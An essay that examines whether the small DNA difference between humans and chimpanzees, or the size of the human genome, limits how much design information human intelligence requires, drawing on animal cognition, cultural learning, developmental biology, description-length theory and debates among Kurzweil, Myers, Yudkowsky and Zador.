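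Here $p_i$ is the share of the display taken up by picture $i$. A display of identical pictures has an entropy of 0, however many there are. Two different pictures have an entropy of 1 bit, which is much harder to tell from 0 than the 4 bits of sixteen different pictures.

Penn and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 pictures. When the researchers cut the sample to two pictures, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still recognised "same", but fell to chance on "different" trials. This is what we would expect if they had been judging how varied the pictures were all along. With only two animals, the experiment can't establish much about baboons, let alone apes.

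Chimpanzees' use of tools shows a similar limit. In one puzzle, an animal must push food out of a tube without dropping it into a trap. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees who solve it can also solve a similar tube but not one that looks quite different, while children of four or five quickly learn to solve rotated and rearranged tubes. Penn and colleagues would expect this if apes learn what the apparatus looks like while children learn why the food falls.

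Bownds (2008), in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, reports that most of the researchers who replied to *Darwin's mistake* disagreed with it. Several pointed to flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds. Crows have since passed a matching task with shapes, colours and sizes. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might do better if researchers first gave them the experiences that prepare children for reasoning about relations. Chimpanzees compare relations more easily when they have tokens for "same" and "different", and children under four also tend to need a word for the relation.

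Penn and colleagues can reply that a physical token for "same" changes the problem into an easier one, because the chimpanzee then only has to match two tokens rather than two relations. But the chimpanzee could only do this because it had learned to connect the token with the relation.

A more serious objection is that the tests don't separate the type of reasoning from the amount to remember. "A bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse" contains four things, so anyone who can't hold four things in mind will fail whether or not they have the mechanism. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that human adults given an extra memory task also rely on how objects look instead of how they are related. These adults still have the mechanism, so a shortage of memory alone can produce the failure that Penn and colleagues attribute to a missing one.

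In linguistics, the proposed new mechanism is recursion, the ability to put a unit inside another unit of the same kind. Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed in 2002 that recursion is the only part of language unique to humans. In a later version of the proposal, the mind combines two elements into a unit, which it can then combine with another element. For example, "ate" and "marshmallows" form a unit, which combines with "Wendy" to make a sentence. Worden thought this single operation was too unlikely to have arisen by chance, but it would be the ideal case for the difference argument.

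Some evidence counts against such a sharp division. People get lost in sentences with more than two levels of this nesting, and some languages don't put one sentence inside another. Macaques can learn to treat sequences as nested with extra training, and crows do at least as well as them. Hoffecker, following Chomsky, calls the ability to make endless combinations from a finite set "discrete infinity". Besides humans, he attributes it only to male humpback whales, because of their songs. If he is right about the whales, this ability is not enough for general intelligence.

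If there is a new mechanism, the human-specific DNA has to contain whatever was needed to add it, and that DNA could be as short as the few kilobytes that the stricter limits on selection allow. Much of step 4 would then hold. But Penn and colleagues say that evolution grafted the new system onto the mind we inherited from other animals, which raises the spark-plug problem again. They also rate that inherited mind much more highly than Deutsch does, crediting animals with learning sophisticated rules that they can apply to things they have never seen.

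### Learning from one another

The best-known evidence for the cultural explanation comes from *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). The researchers gave the same tests to large numbers of chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children, who had not yet learned to read or gone to school. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes, and the social tests covered copying a solution, communicating by gesture and reading intentions. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tests but much better than both ape species on the social ones.

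Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if children simply had more general brainpower than apes, they should have done better on every kind of test. In *Human Shared Intentionality and Culture* they add that the scores showed no general factor, meaning that individuals who did well on one kind of test did not tend to do well on all the others. They believe that humans evolved a special ability to share goals and attention, which lets children learn what their group knows. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy even claim that the mental skills of a child who grew up alone on a desert island "would not differ very much" from an ape's.

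The equal scores on the physical tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers deliberately chose children at an age when their physical skills are about the same as a chimpanzee's, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). Older children would have been ahead on those tests too. The children's social lead still appears first, but the social tests may have favoured them. Every experimenter was human, so only the children were dealing with their own species. A blogger at *Thinking as a Hobby* (2008) also complains that the experimenters talked to the children during the tests, and guesses that the children would have done much worse in silence.

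The missing general factor is no better as evidence against scale. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that differences between individuals of one species can have different causes from differences between species. They also suggest that social learning needs more capacity than learning by oneself, because the learner has to keep up with someone else. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the third. If the children's advantage were a special social instinct, it is not obvious why some of the animals could learn the first two stages but not the third.

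Joseph Henrich, a biological anthropologist at Harvard, puts less weight on what one child can do and argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes from communities sharing information across generations. Cecilia Heyes, an Oxford psychologist, goes further and argues that people learn many of their ways of thinking, as well as their knowledge, from others. Reading is the clearest example, because it changes how people handle language but is too recent for natural selection to have produced a specialized mechanism for it. She thinks children also largely learn imitation and the understanding of other minds from others, helped by strong general learning abilities and a sociable temperament.

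Humans can build up knowledge over generations by copying only slightly better than chimpanzees do. Suppose a group invents $i$ new techniques in each generation and passes on a fraction $r$ of the ones it has. In the long run it will have $i/(1-r)$ techniques. If it invents two per generation and passes on 90 per cent, it will have 20, about the number of different tools chimpanzees use. If it passes on 99 per cent, it will have 200 at the same rate of invention.

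Old techniques also suggest new ones. If this adds a further fraction $g$ of the existing stock in each generation, the stock $S$ changes as

$$S_{t+1} = (r+g)S_t + i$$

The stock levels off when $r+g$ is below 1 and grows without limit when it is above 1. With $g$ at 8 per cent and two inventions a generation as before, a group that passes on 90 per cent of its techniques levels off at 100 of them, but one that passes on 93 per cent keeps accumulating them. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a small genetic change could start cumulative culture in a species. The change might lengthen childhood or make adults more patient with the young. A denser population could have the same effect without genetic change, since a technique is less likely to be lost when more people know it.

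Archaeology also suggests that the genetic changes came long before most of what people now do. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* finds that sequences of signs left by hunter-gatherers in central Europe could carry roughly as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, which appeared some 35,000 years later. The comparison is of how much the signs could have encoded, and nobody knows what they meant. But if people had the ability that early, writing probably took so much longer to appear for cultural reasons.

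Chimpanzees raised in human homes show that culture cannot fully explain human intelligence. Genes must at least make humans better at learning from others. Heyes and Henrich can easily accept that, but the desert-island claim goes too far if humans are also better at learning in general.

If the cultural explanation is right, some of the information that produces human intelligence was never in DNA, so the difference argument does not count it. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that an adult's knowledge of language takes up 12.5 million bits, or about 1.6 megabytes, which is hundreds of times the few kilobytes that the stricter limits on selection allow for the genetic change. They also cite an estimate of a billion bits (125 megabytes) for human memory as a whole, which is more than all the listed differences between the two genomes. Nobody needs all of that information to be intelligent,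 but a person with none of it would not be doing science. People have already written much of it down, though, so engineers would not have to rediscover that part.

### Experiments that could decide

More than one of these explanations can be true. A larger memory makes it easier to learn words, and a word like "aunt" then combines several relations into one item, which leaves more memory free for thinking. Genes could supply the first increase in memory and culture the rest. Present evidence favours some such combination over a wholly new mechanism, mainly because the best-understood genetic changes affect the number and growth of neurons, and because apes and monkeys partly succeed at many tasks supposed to be uniquely human. *The prefrontal cortex* also describes a continuum of abilities from monkeys to humans, but it links the large expansion of the very front of the human brain to more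 abstract thinking, so a new use for that region is still possible.

Better tests would vary the type of relation and the number of items separately. If chimpanzees fail whenever a problem has four items, even when the relations are simple, limited capacity is the likely cause. If they fail at relations between relations even when the items stay in view and the chimpanzees have shown they can remember all four, Penn and colleagues are probably right.

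Nobody can run the most direct test of the cultural explanation, Tomasello's child on a desert island, but researchers could repeat Herrmann's experiment without speech and follow the same children for several years. If the children's social skills improve first and predict how quickly they later learn about objects, social learning probably drives their other cognitive gains. If memory predicts both, scale is the better explanation. Testing Wasserman's suggestion would also help, since an ape that learned to reason like an older child after the right upbringing would show that the difference was due to experience.

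## Do gene regulation and development add information that the DNA lacks?

Whether people have a larger brain or a new mechanism, DNA can affect the brain only through living cells. Many biologists think this makes it pointless to count base pairs, because DNA is only one of the things that shape the brain. They argue that genes act in combinations, so a few thousand of them can do far more than their number suggests. They add that DNA does nothing until a cell reads it, and that this cell begins as an egg inside a mother. In their view, the brain then grows through countless interactions between cells, which also respond to the outside world, and nobody could work out the result by reading the genome.

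Most of this is true, but it weakens the difference argument only if some of the information needed for a human brain comes from outside the DNA.

### Combinations of genes

If 20 genes in a cell can each be on or off, together they have $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible states. Specifying any one of those states takes only 20 bits, or yes-or-no answers, one for each gene. Each extra gene doubles the number of states but adds only one bit, so the number of possible states can be huge even when little information is needed to specify one.

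A subtler version of the objection concerns how one gene responds to others. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) gives the example of the *lac* genes, which the bacterium *E. coli* copies into RNA only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. A table of the possible responses to these two conditions has four entries. With 20 conditions, the table has over a million entries, and filling it in would take over a million bits if the entries followed no pattern. DNA has no room for such a table. The response depends on the DNA letters where regulatory proteins attach, such as those in an enhancer. With 200 of these letters, there are at most $4^{200}$ different responses, so specifying one takes at most 400 bits.

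Some combinations are random. *Beyond Molecular Codes* (Hassan and Hiesinger, 2015) describes a fly gene called *Dscam1*, whose RNA can be spliced in thousands of ways to make thousands of versions of a protein on the surface of neurons. Which version a neuron makes is unpredictable, and the protein mainly helps the neuron to recognise and avoid its own branches, rather than directing it to its partners as an address would. Hassan and Hiesinger compare the versions to the random codes of garage door openers, which work as long as neighbours have different ones, so the genome doesn't need to specify each neuron's code.

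The difficulty of predicting the result does grow quickly with the number of combinations. A biologist might need a million tests to learn how a gene responds to every combination of states of 20 other genes, even though the DNA that controls the response is only 200 letters long.

### The cell as a computer

The definition of description length assumes some fixed programming language, and a cell is a very unusual one. A result called the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter:

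$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

Here $U$ and $V$ are two general-purpose languages, and $c$ is a constant that depends on them but not on $x$. We can run a $V$ program on a machine that only runs $U$ by putting an interpreter in front of the program. The interpreter is a $U$ program that carries out $V$'s instructions. Switching languages therefore adds at most the length of the interpreter to the program.

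If $x$ is complicated enough, the interpreter is a negligible part of the total, but for any particular $x$ it may be longer than everything else. For example, a games console could have Tetris built into its circuits and start the game when the cartridge slot is empty. On that console, Tetris has a description length of zero. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for the console would have to contain Tetris.

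The cell might be a little like that console. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the genome doesn't need to specify physics or chemistry. It contains no instructions for how a protein folds or how a membrane stretches, because molecules do this anyway. They add that anyone who evolves artificial organisms on a computer must also supply a virtual physics. A computer would need an interpreter for the chemistry of cells to get a human brain from 750 megabytes of DNA, and the DNA does not include that interpreter.

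Nobody knows how long that interpreter would have to be. The laws governing atoms and electrons fit on a few pages, so a program that followed every atom in an embryo could be short, but it would never finish running. A program that did finish would need approximations, such as measurements of how tightly thousands of proteins bind to one another, and these could add many megabytes. So the interpreter may be short by the strict definition, which ignores running time, even if any version an engineer could run is long. Much of it probably has nothing to do with thinking, because it would describe things like cell membranes, which a computer doesn't need.

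### What a child inherits besides DNA

A fertilised egg contains much more than the parents' chromosomes. Developmental Systems Theory treats the genome as one of several inherited resources, along with the cell, its surroundings and, in some species, culture. Mitchell and Cheney find this view "decidedly vague", but we can put rough limits on how much information some of these resources could carry.

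Epigenetic marks are chemical changes that affect how cells use DNA without altering its letters. The best-known are the tags found where a C comes just before a G. The genome has about 31 million of these sites. If each site is either tagged or untagged, the tags could hold 31 million bits, or about 4 megabytes. The amount a child inherits must be far smaller, because an embryo removes most of its parents' tags in its first days and adds new ones later.

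The proteins in the egg could hold a similar amount. Suppose that it matters how much of each of 20,000 proteins is in the egg, to the nearest part in a thousand. That takes ten bits per protein, or 25 kilobytes in all. If it also matters how much of each protein is in each of 100 different parts of the egg, the total is 2.5 megabytes. (The egg's mitochondria, which supply its energy, have a small genome of their own, but that adds only about 4 kilobytes.)

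These are crude estimates of capacity, most of which probably holds no new information. Mitchell and Cheney note that the parents' genomes directed both the marks on the egg and sperm DNA and the proteins in the egg. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, makes the same point about the machinery of the cell and the womb. He thinks that epigenetic marks contain far less design information than the genome, though he invites correction.

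This reply has a gap. The genome specifies the machinery that reads it, but the specification is useless without a first cell. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions that a processor can run, have a similar limitation. People often write a compiler in the same language that it translates, and the source code then specifies the compiler completely, but only for someone who already has a working copy. An old compiler can even insert a feature that appears nowhere in the source code into every new version, and cells could in principle similarly pass on structures that the genome doesn't specify. But natural selection could build very little out of such structures unless cells copied them reliably for thousands of generations.

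If the egg does contain information that the DNA lacks, humans and chimpanzees probably share most of it. Both species develop from very similar eggs, spend eight or nine months in the womb and have nearly identical proteins.

### Growing a brain

Nielsen pointed out that the genome is too small to list every connection in a human brain. Hassan and Hiesinger think a full list would only move the problem, because biologists would then have to explain where the list came from. A genome may be large enough to list the connections of a tiny nervous system. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* notes that the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, with much the same wiring in every worm of an inbred strain. Naming the two neurons at each synapse takes about 16.5 bits, so the whole list would take about 14 kilobytes. *Constructive connectomics*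 estimates that a naive list of the connections for the mouse would take roughly 10 terabytes, more than 10,000 times the size of the human genome.

Larger brains therefore have to grow by rules. Hassan and Hiesinger describe a computer model in which three simple rules account for how about 5,000 growing nerve fibres in a fly's visual system find their targets. They also cite a child born without the right half of the brain who still had nearly normal vision, because the left half had developed maps of both sides of the visual field. If the child's nerve fibres had each had a fixed target, many would have been sent to the missing half.

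Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist at the Free University of Berlin, draws a further conclusion about AI in *The Self-Assembling Brain*. He argues that the information in a brain has to unfold step by step, which takes time and energy, with no shortcuts. One of his examples is Rule 110, a simple program that repeatedly updates a row of ones and zeros. The new value at each place depends on the old values there and at the two neighbouring places. Three places have eight possible patterns, so the whole rule takes eight bits. But with a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and in general we can only find out what it will do by running it or doing as much work in some other way.

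In an interview for TechTalks' *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (2021), Hiesinger said that a gigabyte of genome can produce "much much more information" through growth. By the measure of description length, that is wrong. If $x_0$ is the starting row and $x_t$ is the row after $t$ steps, then

$$K(x_t) \le K(x_0) + \log_2 t + c$$

approximately, where $c$ covers the rule and the instruction to keep applying it. To reproduce the final row, we only need the start, the rule and the number of steps. Even if there are $10^{30}$ steps, that number takes only about 100 bits. What growth produces in quantity is structure that was hard to foresee. Hiesinger seems to accept this in Brain Inspired's *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger* (2022), a podcast interview, where he says that it takes very little information to grow a brain, but that nobody can tell from this information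 what the brain will look like.

Development involves a great deal of chance, but the formula assumes a process with none. Two branches cut from one apple tree and grafted onto different roots will grow into trees of different shapes. Hassan and Hiesinger say that Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum, never branch in exactly the same way, even if they are genetically identical. A complete description of one person's brain would have to record all these chance differences, so it could easily be longer than the genome. *Lost in translation* compares the genome's 6 billion bits with a common estimate of 100 trillion bits for the brain's synapses, and concludes that much of the brain's architecture cannot be the same in everyone. A recipe for intelligence can leave out whatever differs by chance between intelligent people.

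The neuroscientists Rodney Douglas and Kevan Martin use the genome's size to argue that brains are simpler than they look. In their part of *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”* (DeFelipe, Douglas and colleagues, 2016), they estimate that recording how every connection in one human brain changes over a lifetime would take $10^{22}$ bytes, while the embryo has about a gigabyte of genetic information. According to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's work on complexity, which they cite, an object cannot be more complex than the program and data that produce it. They infer that most of the $10^{22}$ bytes would be redundant. This is right for the regular patterns that interest them, but some of the remaining bytes must record chance events and experience, which the genome does not contain.

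Hiesinger's "no shortcuts" is also less of an obstacle to engineers than it sounds, because a machine that does the same job as a brain need not have the same wiring. Predicting a particular brain without growing it may well be impossible, but engineers don't need to do that. Hiesinger told TechTalks that no one had yet demonstrated an artificial network, evolved and grown from a genome, that could do what ordinary deep learning could not. In the podcast he added that training a network this way, even for one task, takes far more time and energy than ordinary training. This increases the computation needed without making the recipe any longer.

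### A compressed model of the organism

Mitchell and Cheney try to make the recipe idea more precise by comparing the genome to part of a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. The network's encoder compresses pictures of horses, for example, into a small set of numbers, and its decoder turns the numbers back into pictures. Training adjusts both until the output nearly matches the original pictures. The decoder can then turn new numbers into pictures of new horses. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA is the small set of numbers and the growing embryo is the decoder.

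The analogy explains why biologists rarely find one gene for one feature. The numbers in the middle of an autoencoder usually don't correspond to single parts of a horse, such as its legs or tail. Each number can slightly change the whole picture. Mitchell and Cheney also use the analogy to explain why development can tolerate many mutations, since the decoder has to produce an acceptable horse even from slightly different numbers.

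An autoencoder's decoder may have millions of learned parameters, and a hundred numbers are useless without them. If the cell were a decoder of this kind, most of the information would be in the cell, and the length of the DNA would be a poor measure of the recipe. But Mitchell and Cheney point out that an embryo builds its own decoders as it grows. The genome specifies the proteins that make a new type of cell, and that cell then reads other parts of the genome. So the DNA contains most of the decoder as well as the numbers, and the whole-genome argument still holds if we add the physics and the first egg, which the DNA does not contain.

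The analogy raises another problem for the difference argument. In some programs that generate faces, a small change to the numbers fed to the decoder makes a person look older or adds glasses. The change is short because the decoder already contains so much information about faces. If the step from ape to human was like that, we could learn little from its length about the knowledge that made it work, which is the spark-plug problem again.

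### Kurzweil and Myers

The clearest public dispute over this question took place in August 2010, after the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued that engineers would soon be able to reverse-engineer the brain. According to a calculation in press reports of his talk, the genome contains about 800 million bytes, which compress to about 50 million once redundancy is removed. In this calculation, half of that is for the brain, which gives 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

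In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, the biologist PZ Myers wrote that the genome is the data and the development of the organism is the real program. His main example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that helps control how cells grow and multiply. Biologists had to find out what it does by experiment, because its effects depend on other proteins and on the state of the cell, and nobody could have calculated them from the sequence. Myers predicted that by 2020 no computer would be able to take an unknown protein sequence and describe all the protein's functions. Programs such as AlphaFold can now predict the shapes of proteins, but these predictions don't describe all of a protein's functions.

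Myers was right that the sequence doesn't reveal the function, but difficulty in understanding the function doesn't mean it needs more bits than the sequence. Calling the genome "data" doesn't reduce the count either, because a program's data has to be counted along with the program. Myers also unfairly claimed that Kurzweil's method would reduce the RHEB gene to about 12 bytes. The gene's coding letters take 138 bytes at two bits each, and most of the compression would come from repetitive DNA elsewhere in the genome.

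Kurzweil answered that he had meant only that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. He said he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain by reading the genome. He added that the brain is highly repetitive, with one module in the cerebellum repeated about ten billion times.

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that the size of a seed doesn't limit a process that keeps adding information. By Kurzweil's reasoning, he wrote, we could count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games contain very little information. The analogy fits learning well but growth poorly, because programmers write software and load it from outside, while no one loads anything into an embryo. Myers also objected that each neuron is unique in ways that the genome does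 not specify and that matter to the brain. If so, those differences must come from chance or experience. Chance doesn't explain why they are useful, so the useful ones must mostly come from experience or from growth rules that the genome does specify.

The neurologist Steven Novella gave both Kurzweil and Myers some credit in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), but agreed more with Myers. He argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input, and the parts of the brain that handle language need exposure to language. This is the best argument on Myers's side, because the environment does add information.

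It is harder to judge how much information the developing brain takes in from the outside world, because some activity that looks like a response to experience arises without it. Hassan and Hiesinger describe waves of activity that sweep across a ferret's retina before it can respond to light. These waves help to sort the nerve fibres from the eyes into layers, but they carry no information about the world. Learning a language does require outside information, since a child can't develop the vocabulary of Catalan without exposure to it.

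Kurzweil was right that the genome limits the inherited part of the brain's design, if the limit also allows for the cell and its chemistry. His figure of a million lines is much less well supported. It relies on a sixteenfold compression that probably requires discarding neutral DNA, which would not be lossless. Like Reese's estimate, it also treats a byte of DNA as equivalent to a byte of source code.

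### Useful design from a short seed

Byrnes has a more general answer to the idea that growth creates information. The game Minecraft generates a world from a short number, its seed. Suppose a player wants a particular arrangement of blocks, at a particular place, that takes 100 bits to specify. The generator is complicated, but it is no more likely to produce this arrangement than any other, so the player would have to try about $2^{100}$ seeds, or roughly $10^{30}$, to find one that works. That seed will usually be about 100 bits long, so the player has only moved the specification into the seed. Similarly, a protein made from a random DNA sequence folds in a complicated way but is almost certainly useless.

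The argument depends on the generator having no bias towards the wanted result, but physics does have some useful biases. Fatty molecules in water form closed bubbles without any instructions. A cell gets much of its membrane's structure this way, so its DNA doesn't have to specify the position of each molecule. A growing organism therefore gets some of its useful design from physics rather than from its DNA.

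But physics is unlikely to supply anything very specific. Byrnes gives the example of a connection between two small groups of neurons that makes the body burn less energy to keep warm when it is short of food. Nothing in chemistry makes this connection more likely than one that gives a hungry animal goosebumps, so some of the DNA has to specify it. The DNA probably has to specify a method of learning too, unless physics favours that method for some reason.

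Byrnes agrees that learning is an exception, because a brain that learns takes in useful information from the world.

He also thinks there is a stronger reason than the size of the genome to expect a simple method. People can learn rocket engineering, although their distant ancestors did nothing like it. Evolution therefore cannot have given them specific knowledge of rockets, and their learning method must rely on very general assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are made of other things. This argument does not depend on cells or DNA letters, but it gives no figure in bits, and a method that relies on general assumptions could still need a lot of machinery to apply them.

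### The engineer's total

For someone who wants the inherited design of a human brain as a computer program, the upper limit is therefore longer than the genome:

$$K(\text{design}) \le |\text{DNA}| + |\text{interpreter}| + |\text{egg}| + c$$

The bars stand for lengths in bits, and $c$ covers a few instructions for putting the parts together. The DNA is at most 750 megabytes, and the estimates above suggest a few megabytes for the egg's proteins and marks. The interpreter could be the largest term, but nobody has a reliable figure for it. If the design also includes what a child learns, the child's experience must be added to the right-hand side.

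The formula has no separate term for the combinations of genes or the steps of growth, because they follow from what it already includes. They make the recipe harder to understand but no longer. An engineer could have all 750 megabytes on a disk and still have no idea how the brain works. The interpreter and the egg raise the limit on length. They matter more to Carmack's argument, which starts from the whole human genome, than to Deutsch's, which compares two species with nearly the same cells. If someone already had a chimpanzee's genome and a program that could grow a chimpanzee from it, the listed substitutions and indels would add only about 65 megabytes.

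## Does the comparison apply if engineers do not start from a chimpanzee?

Engineers start with computers, algorithms and existing software. They have no program that can grow a chimpanzee, so the step from chimpanzee to human may not be the one they have to take.

### A patch and a program

In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, one reader supposes that intelligence needs four things, A, B, C and D. Chimpanzees have A, B and C, and humans have all four. The difference between the species is then D, but D alone would not make anything intelligent. This reader thinks the small DNA difference shows only that someone who wanted to breed cleverer chimpanzees could leave most of their genes alone. Another reader of Deutsch agrees that people might need little insight beyond what it takes to build a chimpanzee, but points out that nobody has any idea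 how to build one.

Software updates have the same property. Suppose a video game takes up 100 gigabytes, and players can walk and drive in it but can't fly. A 4-kilobyte update adds flying by using the game's existing code for gravity, scenery and controls in a new way. The update is one part in 25 million of the finished game. It does nothing on an empty disk, because it consists of instructions such as "replace these twelve bytes with those". Its size therefore doesn't measure how much code it takes to write a game with flying from scratch.

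Description length makes the objection exact. Let $a$ be the design of a chimpanzee's brain and $h$ the design of a human one. Take the shortest program that produces $a$, and feed its output to the shortest program that turns $a$ into $h$. The two together produce $h$, so the shortest program for $h$ is no longer than the pair:

$$K(h) \le K(a) + K(h \mid a) + b$$

Here $b$ is the small number of bits needed to join the two programs. The difference argument limits only $K(h \mid a)$, which corresponds to the 4-kilobyte update, and not $K(a)$, which corresponds to the 100-gigabyte game.

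A program that builds a human brain from nothing also works for someone who has a chimpanzee's design and ignores it, so $K(h)$ is at least about as large as $K(h \mid a)$. If turning the chimpanzee design into the human one required a long program, the human design would have to be long too. But if that step requires only a short program, the human design could still be long.

Engineers don't start from nothing either. If $e$ stands for everything they already know how to program, the length that matters to them is

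$$K(h \mid e) \le K(a \mid e) + K(h \mid a) + b$$

Deutsch in effect sets $K(a \mid e)$ close to zero, because he thinks programmers already know how to produce what apes do. Another reader in the LessWrong thread took the opposite view: "What our AIs are missing is not what separates us from the apes." This reader thought that giving the AI systems of the time an ape's abilities would produce a strong AI. If so, nearly all the remaining work is in $K(a \mid e)$, the term Deutsch leaves out.

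### The whole genome instead

The simplest way to fix the comparison is to leave out the chimpanzee and use the whole human genome. It contains the DNA for A, B, C and D together, so its 750 megabytes limit their sum, apart from what the egg and the chemistry of the cell add. Starting from the chimpanzee gives a slightly looser limit of about 815 megabytes, because a chimpanzee's genome is about as long as ours and the listed differences add another 65.

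This whole-genome argument avoids the A-B-C-D objection, but its limit is more than eleven times the 65 megabytes. The ratio is even larger if we count only DNA under detectable selection, which comes to about 62 megabytes for the whole genome and at most 2.5 for substitutions on the human lineage. Even so, 62 megabytes is smaller than many ordinary programs, and it covers the liver and the skeleton as well as the brain.

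Genome size can also be a very loose limit. According to *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human. That would be about 30 gigabytes, and presumably very little of it is needed to design a lungfish's brain.

### Yudkowsky's thousand insights

Yudkowsky used the whole-genome argument in a June 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hallquist (2012), in *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, quotes him as saying that the brain is simpler than the Windows Vista operating system. Yudkowsky's reason was that he thought at least 90 per cent of the genome was junk and the rest had only some 30,000 genes for the whole body, not the genome's 750 megabytes as such. He added that each side of the cortex has only 52 major areas.

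The 90 per cent estimate has held up fairly well, since it leaves 75 megabytes, close to the 62 from the later study of selection. But Yudkowsky drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from it than Deutsch or Carmack would. He guessed that people would need about 1,000 deep mathematical insights into intelligence before they could build it, because something so simple was so powerful and so hard to understand. Deutsch expects one insight and Carmack fewer than six. A limit in megabytes is compatible with all three numbers, because a single megabyte could hold a thousand difficult ideas or a long list of simple parts.

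Hallquist doubted that a small, powerful design must contain deep principles. He argued that programmers trying to make Windows much smaller would reuse code and find tricks suited to their own situation, but would not learn from this how to write a much more powerful operating system. A reader replied that reusing code can teach this, and described a project that aimed to do the work of Windows, Office and a web browser in about 20,000 lines, enough to fill one book. One short piece of code drew everything on the screen, so making it possible to rotate a window took only two more lines. Evolution may well have compressed the brain's design through both situation-specific tricks and general principles, and we can't infer the proportion from the size of the genome.

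Hallquist also thought that Yudkowsky's count of 52 areas left out a good deal of complexity. Damage to Broca's area makes it hard to produce speech, while people with damage to Wernicke's area speak fluently but often make no sense. He inferred from such differences that each area probably has its own specialized wiring. Neuroscientists understand only a few such circuits. One of them detects where a sound comes from. Nerve fibres of different lengths carry signals from the two ears, so a particular neuron receives both signals at the same moment only if the sound came from a particular direction.

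This is a good argument against expecting a single trick to explain the whole brain. It is a weaker argument about AGI, because an engineer can locate a sound by comparing the signals from two microphones, without copying the brain's circuit. The fact that the brain has many areas also doesn't prove that each has a long, separate design. Another reader pointed out that when a child's brain is damaged, other regions can take over the lost functions, which suggests that much of the cortex learns in a similar way.

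Hallquist's remaining objection was that a brain also takes in information from its surroundings. One commenter on Hallquist's post answered that a newborn has taken in very little and can already learn. An engineer could design only a newborn's brain and then give the machine a few years of experience.

### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, calls the mismatch between the small genome and the large brain the "genomic bottleneck". In *A critique of pure learning*, which he published in 2019, he takes a human brain to have $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand synapses each. Naming the neuron at the far end of a synapse means picking one out of $10^{11}$, which takes

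$$\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37 \text{ bits}$$

so the $10^{14}$ synapses need $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits, or about 460 terabytes. That is some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* arrives at a lower total because it allows only one bit per synapse and leaves out the addresses.

Zador argues that most animals must be born with much of their useful wiring because they don't have time to learn it, so learning doesn't explain the mismatch. A colt walks within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The genome must therefore contain rules for a lot of useful wiring, and a rule can be very short. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a simple grid of any size.

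Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful as well as unavoidable. Suppose someone has to guess what follows 2, 4, 6 and 8. A curve with five adjustable numbers can fit all four points and still predict 42. A straight line has only two, so if it fits the points it has to predict 10. Similarly, a genome too small to record every detail of what worked for earlier animals may keep the patterns that work more generally.

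He finds no evidence that human brains use any fundamental principle that mouse brains lack, and he thought in 2019 that the gap between a mouse and a human might be much smaller than the gap between AI and a mouse. In the LessWrong reader's terms, A, B and C would be most of the work and D a small addition. He agrees with Deutsch that the last step is short, but he sees this as a reason to aim for mouse-level AI first.

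Zador may not even think that D is mainly in the DNA. In slides titled *Critique of Pure Learning*, he suggests that humans may not be much better at learning than other apes and owe their success to culture, first spoken and then written. Culture "breaks the genomic bottleneck", as he puts it, because it passes on knowledge that doesn't have to fit into a genome.

### A small network that writes a large one

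Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built a working model of the idea with two artificial neural networks. The large network corresponds to the brain and does a task, such as recognising handwritten digits. The small one corresponds to the genome and produces the large network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another.

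For the digit task, each neuron in the large network has a label of ten binary digits. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons that can connect produces all the large network's connection weights. The labels take up no space in the artificial genome because they follow a fixed numbering scheme.

Shuvaev and colleagues trained the two networks in turn. In each round, the large network first trained on 10,000 images. The small network then learned to reproduce the resulting weights, and its imperfect copy became the large network's starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, they tested how well the large network performed with the generated weights before any further training. Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on both image tasks.

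| Task | Weights and other parameters in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

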